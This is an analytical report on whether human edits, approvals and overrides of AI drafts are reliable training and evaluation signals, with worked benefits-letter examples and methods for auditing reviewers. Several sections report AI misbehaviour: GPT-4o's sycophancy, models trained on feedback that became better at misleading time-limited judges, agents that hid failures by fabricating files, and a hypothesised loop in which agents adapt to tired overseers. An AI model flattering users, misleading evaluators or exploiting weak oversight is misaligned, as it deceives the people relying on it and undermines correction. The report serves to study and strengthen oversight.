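Retention after five minutes is better evidence than acceptance that a code suggestion works, because by then the programmer may have run the code and deleted what failed. It still doesn't account for bugs found a week later. Retention would be much weaker evidence for a benefits letter, because the caseworker has no test to run. An incorrect figure of €600 would be as likely to remain after five minutes as a correct one, and it could remain for years if the claimant never noticed.

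## What does a model learn when most edits are cosmetic?

Translators have been correcting machine output for much longer than caseworkers have, and researchers have examined some of their edits one by one. In this work, called post-editing, software translates a text and a person edits the result. People who use the edited text to train a model or evaluate the software usually assume that each change marks an error.

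Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, checked that assumption with five translation students, who edited a Finnish machine translation of a BBC web page. Their instructions were to keep as much of the machine's version as possible and make sure that the meaning and grammar were right. Koponen and Salmi counted a change as necessary if the sentence would otherwise have been incomprehensible, ungrammatical or inaccurate. Of the 679 words that the students changed, 271 (40%) had needed no change, and in 36 of those cases the student introduced an error. The students also left 36 words unchanged that needed fixing. More than half of these misses came from the student who had made the fewest changes, so a low number of changes doesn't necessarily mean that the editing was precise.

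Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, extended the work to 33 students and compared three kinds of translation software. Each student edited output from all three. The last column below is the paper's count of necessary edits, including failed attempts, divided by the number of words.

| Software | Share of words edited | Edits that were correct but unnecessary | Necessary edits per 100 words |
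|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 42.2% | 26% | 30 |
| Neural | 42.6% | 35% | 27 |
| Rule-based | 44.9% | 61% | 16 |

Ranking the three systems by how much people edited their output puts the rule-based one last, but ranking them by how much editing they needed reverses the order and puts it first by a wide margin. The differences in the first column are small, the text was only 385 words long, and the last column leaves out errors that no student noticed. Still, people edited the output with the fewest necessary corrections at least as heavily as the others. The habit of deleting optional pronouns explains part of this. Of the 1,200 correct but unnecessary edits to the rule-based output, 456 were deletions, and in the pilot most deletions removed personal pronouns, which Finnish allows but doesn't require.

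The share of unnecessary edits also varies between studies. Koponen and colleagues cite earlier work by de Almeida in which 16% to 25% of the changes were unnecessary, depending on the language pair. All these figures count grammar fixes as necessary, but an auditor who only cares about the amount in a benefits letter would call many of those fixes cosmetic too.

Creative writing is at the other extreme. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 professional writers to improve 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits. In a first round, eight writers described each problem in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into seven categories. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the later edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, redundant exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The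 rest dealt with overwrought prose, missing detail and inconsistent tenses. None of the categories covers factual errors, and the writers chose "Other" only ten times.

Fiction has few facts to get wrong, so that result is weak evidence about other kinds of text. But a benefits letter has one amount and a hundred or more words that somebody might want to change. If the system usually gets the amount right, most of the edits could easily be to the wording.

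### A thousand letters

Suppose the system drafts 1,000 letters and 100 of them state a wrong amount. The caseworker corrects 30 of those and misses the other 70. She also improves the tone of half of all the letters, regardless of whether their amounts are right. She makes no €6 nudges in this example, so every change is an improvement.

Imitation trains the model on the 1,000 letters she sent, 70 of which still have a wrong amount. A model that reproduced them perfectly would be wrong 7% of the time instead of 10%, but the model could easily fail to improve. If all 100 errors have the same cause, such as income from a job that has ended, the log contains 70 of these cases with the wrong amount and 30 with the right one. A model that learned those proportions and then always wrote the most likely amount would get every such case wrong. Misra and colleagues had their models write in roughly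 this way, by choosing the most likely next word at each step.

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) reports a related problem in translation. Training a model to imitate the edited translations also made it more likely to write the original faulty ones, which it had never seen in training. This isn't very surprising when the two versions share most of their words, as the €600 and €780 letters do. Training on preferences instead produced a wider gap in likelihood between the faulty version and the edited one.

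In the office, the caseworker's edits would give preference training 515 pairs, 500 from letters whose tone she changed and 15 from letters where she corrected only the amount. Only 30 pairs differ in the amount, and the correct amount is preferred in all of them. The 70 errors she missed produce no pairs in which a wrong amount is preferred to a right one. She softened the greetings in 35 of those letters, which therefore enter the training data as the preferred versions, but the same wrong amount appears in both versions and its effect mostly cancels out.

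The main problem for preference training is dilution, which can also hide a lack of progress. A developer might test whether the model prefers the edited letter in pairs it hasn't seen. A model that had learned everything about tone and nothing about amounts would get at least 97% of these right, since only 15 of the 515 pairs differ in the amount alone. Misra and colleagues chose their training settings using 200 held-out edits. In a sample of that size from this office, about six pairs would test whether the model had learned to calculate.

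The edit penalty does worse, because it can favor a letter that states the wrong amount over one that states the right amount. Suppose two letters are 100 words each. The first has the right amount but is so brusque that the caseworker rewrites 30 words, for a penalty of 0.30. The second is pleasant but has the wrong amount, so its penalty is 0.01 if she corrects the error and zero if she doesn't notice it.

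A more attentive caseworker would barely change this. The best model, as Misra and colleagues define it, takes the original model's probability for each letter and multiplies it by a factor proportional to

exp(−*c* / *β*),

where *c* is the letter's average edit cost and *β* controls how far training can move the model. Suppose *β* is 0.1. If nobody ever notices wrong amounts, the pleasant letter gains a factor of e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, over the brusque one. If the caseworker catches every wrong amount, it still gains a factor of e<sup>2.9</sup>, or about 18.

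A model can learn to write letters that are both pleasant and correct, but the penalty does little to train it to get the amount right. Between two equally pleasant letters, the correct one has an advantage of a factor of only about 1.1 when the caseworker catches every error, and about 1.03 when she catches 30% of them.

### Which assumption fails?

The proofs for imitation and preference training rely on assumptions about users that can fail for one kind of error while holding for everything else. Suppose each letter includes a rent allowance that comes from another department's files, which caseworkers never open. They never correct a wrong allowance or replace a right one with a wrong one.

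The balance equation compares the chances of these two changes. Both chances are zero, so their ratio is undefined. If we multiply out the fractions to avoid dividing by zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0, which is true whichever allowance is correct, so the log could fit the equation and still contain no information about allowances.

The other assumption is that a single edit has some minimum chance, above zero, of producing the best possible letter. This fails if nobody changes allowances, because the minimum chance is then zero, and the theory no longer guarantees that editing brings the letters closer to the best model. The office could go through many rounds of editing and retraining and end up with perfect greetings but the same share of wrong allowances.

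Defining the best model as the one whose letters get the least editing doesn't help. Letters with the wrong allowance get as much editing as letters with the right one, so the "best" model produces the same mix of right and wrong allowances as the original.

An average can hide this failure. The caseworker who catches 30 of 100 wrong amounts might catch 60% of the 50 that look odd on the page and none of the 50 that she would have to check against another file. The assumption has to hold for each request, so her success with the first group doesn't make up for missing the second.

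### When does more data help?

Some bad edits merely slow learning down. Suppose a share ε of the pairs about amounts are pure whim, as likely to favour the wrong figure as the right one. They cancel out on average, so the remaining pairs still point in the right direction, but the signal is weaker by a factor of 1 − ε. To be equally sure of the direction, a developer needs roughly

1 / (1 − ε)²

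times as many pairs. That means four times as many if half the pairs are whims, and a hundred times as many if 90% are. This may be expensive, but a company with millions of users can afford a lot of noise.

A larger log doesn't remove a bias the way it averages out random scatter. Suppose the caseworker's figures scatter around the right amount with a standard deviation of €50, and also average €6 too high because she likes to be generous. The scatter typically shifts her average by about €5 either way over 100 letters, and by about 50 cents over 10,000. The €6 bias remains, and a model trained on the larger log will reproduce it more reliably.

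Missed errors behave like bias, because a miss always leaves the machine's figure in place. If the office has 70 wrong amounts among 1,000 letters, it will have 700 among 10,000 if it collects ten times as many and catches errors at the same rate.

Taste is partly noise and partly bias. Chakrabarty and colleagues had three writers edit the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average and the others made about 6, and they agreed only moderately on which passages needed work. Their individual quirks would tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but their shared dislikes would not. If most users like warm letters, a model with enough data will reliably learn to write them. Caseworkers at the benefits office may then check these warm, fluent letters less carefully, making the remaining errors harder to catch.

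### The closest thing to a direct experiment

A clean test would take a log of real corrections, add cosmetic edits to a copy, train the same model on each version, and count the factual errors each one makes. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Confident but Wrong*. They trained small language models to improve machine translations from English into Sinhala by imitating professional editors, who were allowed but not required to make stylistic changes.

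For three kinds of text, a larger language model sorted 200 edits by their main purpose. Three native speakers checked 100 of its labels for literature, and all three agreed with 73 of them. In the table, stylistic edits are those that changed wording or style that was already correct, or rewrote the whole sentence without changing its meaning. Distance is the amount of editing needed to turn a translation into the human editor's version, as a percentage of its length, so lower is better.

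| Text | Stylistic edits | Distance: raw translation | Distance: after the trained model's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24.5% | 7.93 | 7.91 |
| Wikipedia | 48.0% | 14.89 | 14.88 |
| Literature | 49.5% | 24.98 | 25.85 |
| Deliberately poor translations | Mostly real corrections | 59.19 | 56.89 |

On literature, the trained model made the translations worse. Two other models also made them worse, one by almost 6 points. In a sample of 200 sentences that the editors had changed, the main model left 71.5% unchanged and matched the editor's version in only eight, seven of which were punctuation fixes. The editors had corrected an error of meaning in 59 of the sentences, and the model matched none of those corrections.

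Some of the model's own changes made the text worse. In one sentence that needed no editing, it changed "must buy" to "will buy". In another, the editor had altered only a pronoun and a verb ending, but the model changed neither and instead turned the word for "cobra" into a non-word.

Two other results make it doubtful that cosmetic edits caused this, although it looks like the effect they would have and the improvement on the poor translations seems to confirm it. Wikipedia had almost the same share of stylistic edits as literature, and training on it did no harm. When Wijesiri and colleagues removed every literature example whose main edit was stylistic, the retrained model did no better than one trained on a random selection of the same size.

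Wijesiri and colleagues blame inconsistency instead. They think the literature editors fixed the same kind of problem in conflicting ways, so the model had no stable rule to learn. They measured how strongly each kind of edit pushed the model's parameters during training. Style edits were the largest group for literature but had the weakest average push, because different style edits pushed in opposite directions and cancelled out. This is noise in the sense above, but here it did more than slow learning. The model had only 5,728 training examples from literature, and a much larger set might have helped.

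Wijesiri and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational. Their main score also measures closeness to one editor's version, so a good alternative translation lowers the model's score. The experiment therefore can't show whether cosmetic edits make a model less accurate, but it gives a reason to doubt that filtering out the greetings would be enough to fix the caseworkers' log. If one caseworker ignores income from a job that has ended and another spreads it over the year, a model will have trouble learning from their corrections even if nobody edits the prose.

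### Training on approval

Giving a thumbs-up takes one click, which is less effort than typing an edit. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

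In a longer account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but good ratings from a trial with real users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. OpenAI had used user approval to help train the model and then to help judge whether it was ready. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it trained its system on unchanged letters and then took a rising share of unchanged letters as proof that the new version was better.

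The episode wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't report the effect of the ratings alone. The feedback also came from ratings rather than edits, and ratings can reward flattery more directly.

Wen and colleagues (2024) had already tested the idea under controlled conditions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used standard training on human feedback for two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

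The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment are old by now, and judges with more time would probably have caught more errors. But the time limit makes the study more relevant to an office where a caseworker has to finish a batch by five o'clock. The outcome was also worse than anything in the thousand letters, because training made the errors harder to spot. With the letters, the model learned about tone while the caseworker's ability to spot errors stayed the same.

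More recent research suggests that users still approve of the wrong things. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models validated users more often than human judges did in the same situations, yet users preferred and trusted those models more. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that in some real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, users' beliefs, values or actions became less in line with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. Neither finding shows how training on such ratings would change a model, but both are reasons to be careful about doing so.

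### Could the problem feed itself?

Mitchell and colleagues think that poor oversight could get worse with each round of training. An alert overseer reads an agent's plan and withholds approval if something is wrong, while a tired one approves it because it sounds fluent. If the developer counts both approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These require even less attention from the overseer, whose judgement weakens further, so the next round of approvals is even less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the developer rewards approval and approval no longer depends on careful checking.

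They call this a "potential" loop and argue for it without testing it as a whole. The evidence for its separate steps is uneven:

- People do become less careful as approvals pile up, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands.
- Training on approval can make outputs more convincing without making them more correct, as Wen and colleagues found.
- Convincing outputs probably get less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.
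- That several rounds of this would keep making both the model and its overseers worse is a prediction.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that models could learn which failures people are likely to notice. They cite a study in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files, but the study doesn't show that the agents learned to do this from careless approvals.

Simple arithmetic suggests that inattention alone isn't enough to produce the loop. Suppose that each new version of the letter-writing system reproduces the edited letters exactly. If caseworkers keep catching 30% of the errors, the share of wrong drafts falls from 10% to 7% and then to 4.9%. If they grow careless and catch 30% in the first round, 10% in the second and 3% in the third, the share falls to 7%, then 6.3%, then 6.1%, so the drafts nearly stop improving but don't get worse.

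The drafts get worse only if training favours wrong letters over right ones. The edit penalty can cause this when a correct letter is brusque and a wrong one is pleasant. Thumbs-up ratings can also cause it when claimants reward good news. If a claimant rates a letter that wrongly promises her €780 above one that correctly offers €600, the developer receives a clear preference for the wrong amount.

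Human approval may also matter less as developers rely more on AI models to judge outputs. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that human feedback can keep correcting the system. But the same shift would also weaken the loop they describe, because a tired person's approval can't do much harm in training if it has little weight. It is unclear whether AI judges would be better at catching wrong amounts, and they may well favor fluent prose as people do.

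Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for the loop in practice by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. If its summaries became shorter and more confident late in the day, the agent might be adapting to weaker oversight. A developer would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as people saving their simpler tasks for the afternoon.

### When cosmetic edits are the right data

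Style edits can still be useful data for learning style. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers to compare versions of the same paragraphs, and they generally preferred the ones that other writers had edited. Versions that a language model had edited using those other writers' examples came second, and the unedited AI text came last. So the model learned something that experts valued from edits that had no bearing on factual accuracy.

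Edits also give more specific feedback than the usual comparison of two AI drafts. If both drafts are full of clichés, an annotator can only choose the less irritating one, while a writer who edits a draft shows which phrase was bad and what would have been better.

The amount of editing is a cruder guide, even to style. The writers edited the paragraphs they rated lower more heavily, but the correlation was only −0.31, so differences in rated quality account for about a tenth of the variation in how much they changed. A developer who wants a better writing style should learn from what people changed as well as how much they changed.

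The benefits office can therefore use its caseworkers' edits to improve the model's greetings, as long as it has another way to check the amounts. Programmers often have one because they can run tests. The office could pay an expert to recalculate a random sample of letters. If 10% of the drafts are wrong, an expert who checks 100 would find about ten errors and confirm the other 90 amounts. That is a third as many corrections as the caseworker made in 1,000 letters, but her letters also included 70 wrong amounts that she approved.

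Adding a second signal isn't enough if the first one outweighs it. OpenAI already had a primary reward signal for GPT-4o, but concluded that the update had weakened that signal's influence. With 485 pairs about tone and only 30 about amounts, the office would have to give the pairs about amounts far more weight than their share of the data, then check the new model's amounts separately from its prose.

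It might be simpler to have ordinary software calculate the amount from the claimant's file. The language model would then copy the result into the letter and write the words around it, and the caseworker's changes of tone would be the right feedback for training the model. Her change from €600 to €780 would matter a great deal to the people who maintain the calculation. But if it went into the model's training data, the model might learn to alter figures that it was only supposed to copy.

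## How can overrides be collected so that they stay informative?

An organisation can start by keeping the system's original output next to the version a person approved. If the benefits office saves only the letters it sends, nobody can tell later whether a correct €780 came from the system or from the caseworker. If it keeps both figures and then learns the right amount, it can score each one, as companies do when they calculate forecast value added.

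*For the record*, a review of software that turns clinicians' speech into notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who had kept only the finished notes would have seen only the 7.8% and might have credited the software for it.

Storage costs little, although the drafts contain personal data that the office then has to protect. The hard part is learning the right amount.

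### Planting known errors

One solution is to seed the drafts with known errors. Suppose a supervisor takes 50 letters with amounts she has verified, changes each amount to a wrong one, and mixes the letters into the month's 1,000 drafts. If the caseworker corrects 15 of the 50, the caseworker's catch rate is 30%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from roughly 19% to 44%. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 seeded errors.

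The office can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors she missed. If she corrected 30 real errors in the same month and catches real errors at the same rate as seeds, the drafts contained about 30 / 0.30 = 100 real errors, and she missed about 70. Given the interval around her catch rate, the total could be from about 70 to about 160. The office also has to know how often she changes sound amounts, because a caseworker who changed every amount would catch every seed. With both rates, it can calculate a likelihood ratio.

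*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking the catch rate on seeded faults over time and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing, but this is a fair conclusion only after the operator has seen enough outputs. If one letter in 1,000 is wrong, a careful caseworker could easily read 500 without finding anything to correct.

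All of this depends on the seeds being about as hard to spot as real errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to plant contradictions in research papers, and acknowledges that unnatural wording may make them easier to recognise than genuine mistakes. If the seeds are too easy, the benefits office will underestimate how many errors the caseworker misses. Suppose she catches 30% of the seeds but only 15% of real errors. If she corrects 30 real errors, the office will estimate that she missed 70, when she actually missed about 170.

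Omissions are particularly hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. In the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers have the same difficulty. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in an AI-drafted legal document indicates what is missing from it, so a reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the work. A caseworker could read every line of a letter that leaves out a housing supplement and find nothing wrong. An office that plants only wrong figures won't learn how often its caseworkers miss omissions.

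Airports have long used seeding, with software that projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* advises pooling many results before judging anyone, and keeping a large library of threats that represents the items screeners have to detect. The benefits office should do both. Fifty seeds are too few to rank caseworkers, and staff will soon recognise a small set of fake letters and warn each other about them. They will recognise even a large set if every seed has, say, a claimant number that doesn't exist.

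Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, a pattern that *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls the prevalence effect. If 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, adding 50 seeds raises the share of wrong drafts from 1% to almost 6%. The caseworker may then look harder than she would in an ordinary month, and her catch rate will overstate how many errors she normally catches. The office can avoid this by seeding every month, since the extra alertness is then permanent. Adding a second reviewer is less likely to help, because people who see the same low rate of errors tend to miss them in the same way.

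The 35 seeds the caseworker missed must not reach a claimant, so the mailing system has to hold every seeded letter, whatever she does with it, and someone has to test that hold before the first batch. The office must also remove the seeds from its training data, or the next version of the system will learn from amounts the supervisor deliberately got wrong.

Developers have started using planted failures to test AI reviewers sooner than human ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside testers have planted failures in agents' activity to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. It also reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

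### Auditing letters that nobody changed

An audit looks for the errors that are actually there, including kinds that nobody thought to plant as seeds. An expert takes a random sample of approved letters and recalculates each amount from the claimant's file. She doesn't see the draft, because its figure could influence hers.

If 70 of the 970 letters with unchanged amounts are wrong, an audit of 100 of them will find about seven. At 20 minutes per letter, the audit takes the expert about 33 hours, so offices will want to keep the sample small. But a small sample can reassure people too easily. Even if an audit of 100 letters finds no errors, as many as 3% of the approved letters could be wrong.

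Gaube and colleagues' framework includes a similar role, a senior radiologist who audits front-line colleagues' decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes audits for companies that use AI in their own research. For random subsets of AI outputs, a company would record whether and how a person reviewed each one, which defects were found, how severe they were and how long it took to find them. If reviewed outputs had as many defects as unreviewed ones, the company would have reason to doubt its reviews, provided it had first checked that people weren't choosing to review the hardest outputs.

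The sample should include cases that no automated check has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-assistance payments and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags. If they correct only 60%, reviewing flagged cases alone brings 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary reviews, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raises that number to 24. Seeded errors are a practical way for a real agency to measure the correction rate instead of assuming it.

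### Testing for information the system lacks

Audits and seeded errors measure how many errors people catch. They don't show whether people use information the system lacks or only reread what it has already used, which matters when deciding whether their overrides are worth learning from. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this.

The idea is to find two cases in which the system received the same inputs but a person made different choices. If the person's choices keep matching what happened later, they must have used information that the system did not receive.

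Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score for such patients uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to come back within 30 days. The test works as follows:

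1. Pair up patients who have the same values for all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the two patients' admission decisions.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffling 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions do better than the real ones, splitting ties at random.

If the physicians used only the nine facts and their own whims, swapping decisions between patients with the same nine facts would not make the decisions worse on average. If the real decisions were better than nearly all the shuffled versions, the physicians knew something beyond those facts.

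A pair is informative only if the two patients got different decisions and had different outcomes. Only 44 of 1,000 exactly matched pairs met both conditions. In 42 of them, the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and discharged the other, so swapping the decisions would have added errors. In the other two, swapping would have removed errors. If the physicians had no private information, the split should have been about 22 to 22, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. With only 100 pairs, six were informative, and their five-to-one split wasn't quite convincing (*p* = 0.061).

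The physicians' decisions were correct only 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time. Physicians admit generously because wrongly sending someone home is worse than wrongly keeping them, and they admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, against 73% under the rule. Their decisions are still useful to someone who cares only about accuracy, because they contain information that no algorithm could extract from those nine facts. An override log can therefore be worth studying even when the reviewers are less accurate than the machine.

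To run the test, the benefits office would pair files with the same inputs and check whether the caseworker tended to change the letter that an audit later found wrong. It would need many pairs, with audited amounts for both letters in each. If the system reads hundreds of facts about each claimant, few files will match, and Alur and colleagues concede that their method doesn't scale well to many inputs. They also describe a version that matches cases on the algorithm's prediction, so the office could pair two letters that both proposed €600. A positive result would then mean that the caseworker adds something to the draft, though she might only be correctly reading a file that the system had misread.

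The test produces one result for everyone whose decisions it includes. It doesn't identify which caseworkers have the information or show that their overrides do more good than harm. A negative result is also weak evidence if few of the pairs mattered.

The test also assumes that a decision doesn't affect the outcome used to judge it. That is reasonable for a benefits letter, since the claimant's correct entitlement doesn't depend on what the caseworker types. The assumption fails when people act on a prediction to change what happens. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who had access to a risk prediction for each student and logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting. The analysis covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five kinds of help, which made up two-thirds of the help logged,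 were linked to students' grades or whether they stayed enrolled in ways that their records on entry couldn't explain.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that such data alone can't establish whether the advisers targeted their help well. Three of the five kinds predicted worse results. For example, students whom advisers told to make an appointment were less likely to get high grades. Advisers probably gave this advice to students who were already in trouble, though the advice itself might have hurt them. Recommending a course schedule predicted that a student would return the next term, but students who plan to return are also the ones who ask about next term's courses.

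The advisers' written notes helped separate these explanations. One adviser wrote that a student's family had no permanent home. Another planned a schedule with classes close together because the student had a health condition that made walking difficult. Such notes, which most override logs lack, let the researchers see that advisers were using facts that were probably missing from the administrative data.

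### Correction or preference?

When a caseworker edits a letter, the office could at least have her click once to record whether the draft was wrong or she just prefers her version.

Suppose, as before, that 100 of 1,000 drafts state a wrong amount, and that the caseworker catches 30 of these and edits the tone of half of all letters. This time she also wrongly "corrects" 18 of the 900 sound ones, or 2%. With accurate labels, the log would look like this:

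| | Wrong drafts | Sound drafts | Chance that the draft was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Any edit | 65 | 459 | 12% |
| Edit labelled as a correction | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| No correction | 70 | 882 | 7% |

She edited 65 of the wrong drafts, correcting 30 and changing only the tone in half of the other 70. If we know only that she edited a letter, the chance that the draft contained an error rises from 10% to about 12%. If we also know that she labelled the edit as a correction, the chance rises to about 63%. The label increases the likelihood ratio from 1.3 to 15, even though she makes the same edits with the same care.

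The label does not reveal the 70 errors she missed, so the office would still need its audits. It also works only if people use it honestly, and even a little mislabelling can make it much less informative. If she marks 10% of her tone edits as corrections, the 63% falls to 35%, because there are so many more tone edits than real corrections. She has a reason to do this if her manager treats corrections as a sign of diligence. If the "correction" button opens a long form, she has a reason to label corrections as preferences instead. If she did this with a third of her corrections, the remaining ones would be as reliable as before, but ten real errors would disappear from the error statistics.

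Reason codes, where people pick an explanation from a list, have a discouraging record. The demand planners' notes were too poor to explain their past changes, and doctors who have to give a reason for dismissing a safety alert often put just as little effort into it. A longer list probably makes this worse, because finding the right reason takes more time and people are more tempted to pick the first one.

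Software can check some labels against the edits and flag suspicious ones, such as a "correction" that changes only the greeting or a "preference" that changes the amount. A flagged label may still be right, for example if the greeting named the wrong person, so a supervisor could read a few dozen flagged edits each month and discuss them with staff.

Medical projects have begun to record errors separately from editing. The usual measures of clinicians' changes to AI-drafted replies are still edit distance and message length, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Neither shows whether a clinician fixed a wrong dose or a cold tone. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes. The software's vendor reported how much of the text they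 edited. A separate survey asked physicians about four types of error, including omissions and invented content, and had them rate, from 0 to 5, the harm each error could do if left uncorrected.

An overseer needs that second record, but the physicians completed it for only 356 notes, or 4.7%. If they tended to fill it in when something had gone wrong, or when they had spare time, those notes may not represent the rest. The planned study in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* avoids this by making the evaluation part of the approval step. The treating physician will rate the quality of every AI-generated discharge document and list any errors under seven headings. The record will be complete, but physicians may click through the form to get to the next patient. Requiring the form for a random tenth of documents might produce better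 answers than requiring it for all.

### A first judgement, and a reason for agreeing

Labels describe what a person thought after seeing the draft. The office can find out what she would have thought without it only by asking her before she sees it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that effective review requires the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, and the organisation to track how often the two differ.

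In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, making a judgement before seeing the AI's output didn't fully protect people from the AI's errors. This makes it more important to store the first judgement where nobody can overwrite it. If a caseworker correctly calculates €780, then sees the AI's figure of €600 and accepts it, the claimant still gets the wrong amount, but the office has a record of the right one. It can require a colleague to review any case where the two figures differ by more than €50 before the letter is sent.

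This is a lot of work, because she has to do the whole calculation herself, which the office bought the system to avoid. It makes sense for a random 5% of letters, or 50 a month, which would also keep her in practice and show how well she does unaided. But her first judgements can be wrong, as some of the Colorado child-welfare teams' were.

Reviewers should also have to give reasons for agreeing. If only overrides need an explanation, as in the Polish job centres, reviewers who are short of time have an incentive to approve. An office could remove this incentive by asking caseworkers to explain their decision on a random one in 20 letters, whether they approve or override.

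A good reason for agreeing with the draft includes a fact from the case file that the draft leaves out, such as the date and amount of the claimant's latest payslip. A caseworker who hasn't opened the file can't supply that fact, and an auditor can check it in a minute. "Reviewed and agreed" doesn't show that the caseworker opened the file, and neither does a fluent paragraph alone, because a language model could have written it.

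### Room to object

Some organisations will want to cap how much people can change, even though a cap hides how strongly they disagree. The office could still record strong disagreement by pairing the capped adjustment with an uncapped objection. The caseworker could change any amount by up to 1% on her own authority. If she thought €600 was badly wrong, she would press a different button to object, entering €780 and her reason, and the letter would wait for a second person.

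Stated disagreement can be very informative even when people's changes aren't, as with the teachers who scored educational videos for Dong and colleagues. But the teachers' objections had no consequences for them or anyone else. Caseworkers may object less often when an objection delays a claimant's money and creates work for a colleague.

Someone also has to answer the objections. With the numbers above, there would be 48 objections for every 1,000 letters, 18 of them mistaken. At 20 minutes each, answering all 48 would take 16 hours. If the office doesn't provide those hours, the queue will grow, and the caseworker will learn to add her 1% instead of objecting.

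### Reading what a model has learned

A developer that trains on people's choices or edits can inspect what the model has learned before anyone relies on it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses the problem that the two options in any preference pair usually differ in many ways at once, and a standard preference model doesn't identify which difference mattered. If the caseworker's warmer letters also tend to state slightly higher amounts, the model may learn to favor the warmth, the higher amounts or both.

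The method prompts a language model for reasons why someone might choose each option, then condenses the reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films and privacy for moral dilemmas. It finds the direction in a text model's internal representation that corresponds to each name, and lets the preference model learn only along those directions. After each choice, the software can display in plain language what it has inferred, and the person can correct it.

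In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, each making 20 choices. The model predicted choices it hadn't seen better when restricted to ten named dimensions than when restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Some participants could also edit the inferences, and the table shows how much their edits further improved the predictions.

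| What participants could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength of each inference | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Three of the four results are clear improvements. The fourth is indistinguishable from no effect, yet its participants still preferred the summaries based on their edits and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate. So people can correct a description of what a model has learned and approve of the result without any measurable improvement. A manager's approval of such a description would be a weak safeguard without a test on new cases.

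The named dimensions also covered only about 15% of the variation among the dilemmas and films, and only 6% for responses written by language models, which are the closest of the paper's examples to a benefits letter. Much of the rest is probably irrelevant to what people want. But a developer who used the list only to describe an ordinary preference model, without restricting what the model could learn, might miss a preference for higher amounts because no dimension was named for it. The office can test for this by giving the model pairs of letters that differ only in the amount. If the model scores €606 above a correct €600, nobody should train on it, even if its description sounds sensible.

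### Keeping the edit box without counting its edits

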